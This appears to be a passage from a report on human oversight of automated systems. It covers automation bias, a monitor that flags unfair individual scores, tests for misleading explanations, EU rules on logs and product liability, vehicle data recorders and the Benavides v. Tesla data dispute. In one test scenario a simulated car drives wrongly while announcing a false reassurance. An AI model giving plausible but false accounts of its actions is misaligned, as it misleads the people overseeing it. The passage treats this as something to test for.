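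Explanations mainly improve epistemic access. The Uber operator in Tempe could brake and steer, but no display could have informed her while she was looking at her phone. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They count this as a lack of self-control, and the remedy is to improve the job rather than the explanation. Waymo's staff in San Francisco were overloaded with requests, and even a perfect explanation of each one would have taken time to read.

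Some safeguards can backfire. An overseer who has to write a report each time she overrules the system may let a doubtful decision stand. Showing her the system's answer first can bias her judgement, so Sterz and colleagues mention designs that withhold it until she has made up her mind. However, people are less willing to accept systems that make them think first. Sterz and colleagues also warn of *automation bias*, the habit of relying on a system's output instead of looking for oneself. It is most likely when the system nearly always works, because checking it then seems a waste of time.

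The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. The designer has to supply the numbers, such as how many requests one person can answer in a minute. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research into good working conditions to extend the list with advice for interface designers. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely.

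### A monitor that flags suspicious scores

Biewer and colleagues designed a tool to give overseers better epistemic access. It monitors a program that scores people, such as applicants for a job or a university place, and checks whether similar people receive similar scores. The check adapts func-cleanness, the finer contract from their diesel work. For each real applicant, the tool generates slightly different ones and searches for a pair that breaks the contract.

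In one example, a program combines five marks between 0 and 1 into an overall score. John has 0.2 for special skills and 0.5 for each of the other four marks, and his overall score is 0.67. An invented applicant with 0.13 for special skills and otherwise identical marks scores 0.49. The distance between their marks is √(0.07²/5) ≈ 0.031, so the contract allows their scores to differ by at most 0.001 + 4 × 0.031, or about 0.126. The actual difference, 0.18, is 43 per cent over the limit. If the search finds this pair, the monitor flags John's score and shows the overseer the invented applicant.

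The comparison works like an answer to a "why not" question, showing that John would have scored far worse with slightly lower skills. It does not show whether John's score is too high or the hypothetical score too low, so a person has to decide. In a second, equally hypothetical example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme. One of them, Alexa, would have scored much higher if she had come from the university ranked just below her own. The overseer finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour and suspects discrimination. In another flagged case, she concludes that the applicant's score was too high and rejects the applicant.

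Psychologists and lawyers on the team assessed the idea, mostly favourably. The psychologists expect the monitor to make overseers more aware of problems and better at judging when to trust a score, but only if it has a suitable user interface, which did not exist. They also call for experiments. The lawyers consider the monitor useful before a product goes on sale, during its use and afterwards. They add that the overseer also needs competence, training and authority, which the monitor cannot provide.

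The team lists several limitations. Nobody yet knows how to choose the distances and the limit for a real case, and the choice is partly a moral one. The monitor covers only unfairness between individuals that arises in the program, so it misses marks that were already unfair and unfair treatment of whole groups. Applicants who saw the results could use them to adjust their applications. If the search finds no suspicious pair, the overseer may wrongly conclude that the score has been proved fair.

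This last risk could cancel out the monitor's benefit. Suppose an overseer without the monitor finds six of ten unfair scores that researchers planted among the applications. With the monitor, she finds all five that it flags but only one of the five it misses, because she has stopped reading the rest carefully. Her total is still six, although the monitor worked as designed and she probably feels more confident. Biewer and colleagues planned to compare hiring decisions with and without the monitor, and including planted cases in that comparison would let them measure this effect.

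### Testing for failure

Asking people whether they like an explanation would not have revealed most of these problems. Each needs its own test.

| Failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but false account | Stage runs with a known cause, including some that readers cannot check for themselves | The message gives the wrong cause, and readers accept it |
| Trust without understanding | Compare the real explanation with an empty one of the same length and with none | Trust rises with both texts, but predictions do not improve with either |
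| Overload | Give people a second task and vary the amount of information | They prefer the fuller version but respond later or miss more |
| No time to act | Start a clock at the first word and stop it when the person has completed the right action | The action comes after the deadline |

The empty text might be "The window opened because the conditions for opening were met." This comparison is necessary because earlier research, mentioned by Omeiza and colleagues, found that placebo explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones. The test must also measure prediction, for example with the questions in the resident's acceptance test.

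A test of over-reliance on a car needs to include the most dangerous case, in which the car drives wrongly and gives a convincing reason for it. Neither experiment covered this case. In *What Did My Car Say?* the car drove correctly and sometimes gave a wrong reason, while in the experiment on silent failures it drove wrongly but the display revealed its mistake. Suppose 18 of 20 drivers brake in time when a simulated car misses a pedestrian without comment, but only 11 of 20 do so when it also announces "Road clear, keeping speed". The announcement would have prevented seven drivers from braking in time, even if they said they liked it. The test should also include runs in which the road really is clear, because otherwise a driver who brakes every time would get a perfect score.

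## What the law requires of records and explanations

The owner of the house has a wet floor and a 1,200-euro bill, which each of the three makers has a reason not to pay. What she can demand from them depends largely on European Union law, much of which changed in 2026.

### Which systems the AI Act reaches

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can recognise risks and monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider who puts the system on the market and the deployer who uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and stop the system.

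A designer who planned to overwrite the log after a few weeks would have to keep it for six months instead. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include reasons, so an entry like "air conditioner off" might be enough.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if the standards are late again.

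| System | Position under the AI Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that drives a car | The Act's rules on logs, information and oversight do not apply directly; vehicle law is to adopt corresponding ones | No date in the Act |
| AI that manages road traffic or the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating | High-risk if it is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a lift or a gas boiler | High-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
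| AI in machinery | As for cars, but the Commission must add the requirements to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that runs blinds, air conditioning or windows for comfort | Normally not high-risk | – |

V's old 27-degree rule isn't AI under the Act, because V only carries out a rule that people wrote. The neural network that replaced it is AI, but probably not a safety component. Under the 2026 amendment, a system intended solely for automation or convenience has no safety function. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, but V did not malfunction at noon. This test is based on the failure of one component, so it fits badly when devices that work correctly interfere with one another.

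Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a deployer's decision the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in it and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. That exception excludes traffic control and energy supply, the listed systems that most resemble the ones in this report. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, and it is hard to see how anyone could use the right before December 2027.

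Older products may never have to comply. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the European Union applies this test to each type and model. A firm that sells one unit of a grid controller in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical units for years without the logging duty. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many traffic controllers, must still comply by 2 August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who called the exemption "a loophole" and expected it to encourage firms to sell risky systems early.

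### What the owner would have to prove

The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will probably matter more to makers of home devices. It covers all kinds of products, now expressly including software, and an injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

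Member states have to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. The delays matter to claimants because they normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts in a country without a new law have to apply the old one and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

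Suppose the owner lives in Germany and bought all three devices new in 2027. She must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

| To prove | Without logs | With logs from all three devices |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Photographs and the repair bill | The same, and the time the window opened, to compare with weather records |
| Causal link | V's motor opened the window, but she cannot show why the room was hot | With a model of the room, she can show that V was necessary and that S and T were each enough to heat it |
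| Defect | She has to argue from the outcome: the window opened in an empty house and rain came in | She knows which rule each device followed, but the logs also show that it followed the rule |

The logs help her show the cause much more than the defect. Whether a product is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, which no sensor measures. Her best argument against V's maker may be that a controller which opens windows in empty houses should also close them when it rains. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem* lists another factor in the German bill, which is how a product can foreseeably interact with others that people typically use with it. V's maker could hardly claim that open blinds or an idle air conditioner were unforeseeable. Updates count too, on the government's reasoning that makers who control a product through updates after the sale can still prevent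 defects (Deutscher Bundestag, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

S's maker would argue that the window would have opened without its product. German courts reject this argument when each of two causes was sufficient on its own, and treat both as causes. If several makers are liable for the same damage, the owner can claim the full 1,200 euros from any one of them. The makers must then divide the sum among themselves, for example by Shapley values, but she does not have to wait for them to agree.

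### Disclosure and presumptions

The owner has no logs when she goes to court, but the court can order a maker to disclose evidence if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, the evidence can include design records, test results, monitoring data and documents that the maker first has to compile. Reed Smith adds that courts must be able to order a party to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form. This power is the closest the directive comes to a duty to explain, and a judge could use it to ask V's maker for a readable timeline instead of 40,000 lines of raw log.

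Several presumptions can then help her. If a defendant disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes that its product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the directive's recitals apply this to products that lack a logging function required by law. Article 10(4) covers claimants who still face "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. They need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes that defect or link. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

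These rules give makers mixed incentives. T received the electricity price and discarded it, so no court can order its maker to disclose it. Since no law requires a comfort device to keep that record, the presumption about missing logs does not apply. But the less T records, the harder it is for the owner to prove her case, and the more readily a court may presume what she cannot show. A maker could rebut this second presumption with a good log but would have little to offer without one. The courts have yet to decide whether "excessive difficulties" includes those a maker created by recording too little. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding wording, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

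### The dispute over trade secrets

Disclosure was the most disputed part of the German reform. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and warned that products would become more expensive. Felix Methmann of the consumer federation wanted a right to information before a lawsuit. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, saw little need for that, because a maker that expects a disclosure order has a reason to show its evidence early to deter a hopeless claim.

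Parliament made changes that help each side. Courts can now order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, as well as from the defendant. They can also appoint an independent expert to examine sensitive material such as source code, while the other side has access only through its lawyers. A&O Shearman notes that this also stops co-defendants from learning one another's secrets. That would matter to three makers who may compete.

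If the owner sues only V's maker, the court can ask the makers of S and T for their logs. But as third parties they may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and a refusal does not create a presumption against anyone. She would do better to sue all three makers, but she has to make a plausible case against each, and she may need the logs of S and T to do so.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with the same conflict under data protection law in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to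 tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two interests case by case. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The judges thus rejected a raw explication and favoured something close to an intervention in a causal model. A designer can make this kind of explanation possible by storing the inputs and the model version. However, the judgment concerns fully automated decisions that use personal data and affect people legally or in a similarly significant way. It could help a driver whose insurer's software raised her premium after analysing her braking, but not the owner who wants to know why a window opened.

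### What owners can get from their devices

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, lets the owner obtain data without going to court. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives users of connected products, including cars, free access to the data their use generates, along with the information needed to interpret it. Users can also have the data sent to someone else, such as a repair firm. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must, where feasible, let users access the data directly.

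This is more useful for the house than anything in the AI Act, because the owner can send the data from all three devices to a single engineer. But the Data Act covers only data that the maker designed the product to make retrievable, and it does not require anyone to record more. It also excludes information that a firm derives from the raw data with its own complex algorithms. The Act therefore covers the temperature reading, but it may not cover a computed score that led V's network to open the window. Very small makers are largely exempt, and in exceptional cases a maker can withhold trade secrets if disclosing them would very probably cause it serious economic damage.

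The engineer would still need a model of how the room heats up and a way to align three clocks, and no maker has to provide either.

### Recorders in vehicles

Cars have the most specific rules. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation 157 also requires cars with automated lane keeping to record when the system was on. The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, require data recording as well.

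In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in general. They require audits and continuous monitoring, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later inspection (UN News, 2026). The forum passed the rules under two treaties, one from 1998 and one from 1958, the latter of which has countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft regulation under the 1958 treaty on 28 July, and the text counts as adopted unless enough of them object within six months. It is not yet binding, and officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States voted for the version under the 1998 treaty but will almost certainly not write it into its own law, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

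Under a guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the recorder logs time-stamped events such as switching the system on or off and leaving the conditions it was designed for. In April, the responsible working group agreed to make camera images compulsory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Eight cameras would produce about 10 GB of uncompressed images in that time. This recording window would have covered the 5.6 seconds during which Uber's software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg, though an investigator would also need the labels. According to Sidley, the draft also helps outsiders by requiring protection against manipulation, a standard format, an interface for reading the data, and information from the manufacturer on how to interpret them.

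Lawyers will mainly want to know whether the person or the system was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that in Great Britain a record showing that the system was in control would move legal liability from the person on board to the company responsible for the system. More detailed data help reconstruct what happened and how the system responded.

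The United States relies on crash reports. A 2021 standing order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Firms can ask the agency to keep their account of the crash and the software version confidential, which removes much of what an outsider would need to explain the crash. The order doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, so the figures on Waymo's stops in San Francisco were collected under California's rules. In December 2024, NHTSA also adopted a rule that lengthens the period recorded before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raises the recording rate from two to ten readings a second.

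### A disputed recording

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows why the location of data can matter as much as their content. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

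The claimants wanted the data the car had collected around the crash, but Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert working for the claimants then recovered the data from the car's computer and found evidence that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It awarded about 243 million dollars against Tesla, 200 million of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

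Jurors do not publish their reasons, so nobody can say how much the missing data influenced them. But the claimants needed a lawsuit and a specialist to obtain a recording that their opponent had received on the day of the crash. A standard interface on the car, like the one in the UN draft, would have made the dispute much shorter. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineers' association, notes that when a car has no human driver, the system could provide the only account of a collision.

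### Nobody has to explain the combination

Almost all these duties concern one product and the firm behind it. The AI Act requires logs from a single system, and the UN rules require them from a single vehicle. The Product Liability Directive goes further by requiring courts to consider foreseeable interactions with other products, but the claimant still has to work out what the interaction was. In San Francisco, no rule required anyone to combine the records of the utility, the traffic lights and the cars.

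Some rules make such an account harder. To protect privacy, the UN rules for event data recorders exclude from their scope the vehicle's identity, its location and the date and time of the event, according to an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Without the time, an investigator cannot match the recording to a traffic light's log. The recorder for automated driving, however, does store time stamps.

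The case for stronger duties is that makers are likely to record too little unless the law requires more. A record of reasons mostly benefits claimants, investigators and makers of neighbouring products, rather than the firm that keeps it. A firm that keeps a better log than its competitors may make itself the easiest one to sue.

Opponents' first objection is cost. The EU conceded in 2026 that complying with the AI Act was a heavier burden than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the latest changes "more cosmetic than real". The objection is stronger against some duties than others. T's fuller log entry took 200 bytes, but testing every combination of home devices on the market would be impossible. Secrecy is a weaker objection now that German courts can send an expert to inspect the code,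 though small claims will rarely justify the expert's fee.

The privacy concern is harder to answer, because a joint log would reveal the owner's habits far more reliably than any one device's log. Keeping the three logs separate and combining them only after an incident would reduce the risk.

A stronger duty could also produce paperwork without improving understanding. The draft standard for robot recorders already allows records that contain neither decisions nor reasons. If the law required only "an explanation", many firms would supply a paragraph that nobody had tested on readers.

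These objections count against a general duty to explain how products from different makers interact, at least while each maker can choose a causal model that clears its own device of blame. They count much less against a narrow duty to keep records. Legislators could require any connected product that acts on its surroundings to record the reason for each action, its software version and its clock error, and to preserve the records from the relevant hours when the owner reports damage. Settling the 1,200-euro claim would then require one engineer with a model of the room, whom the court could appoint, instead of three makers with a model each.
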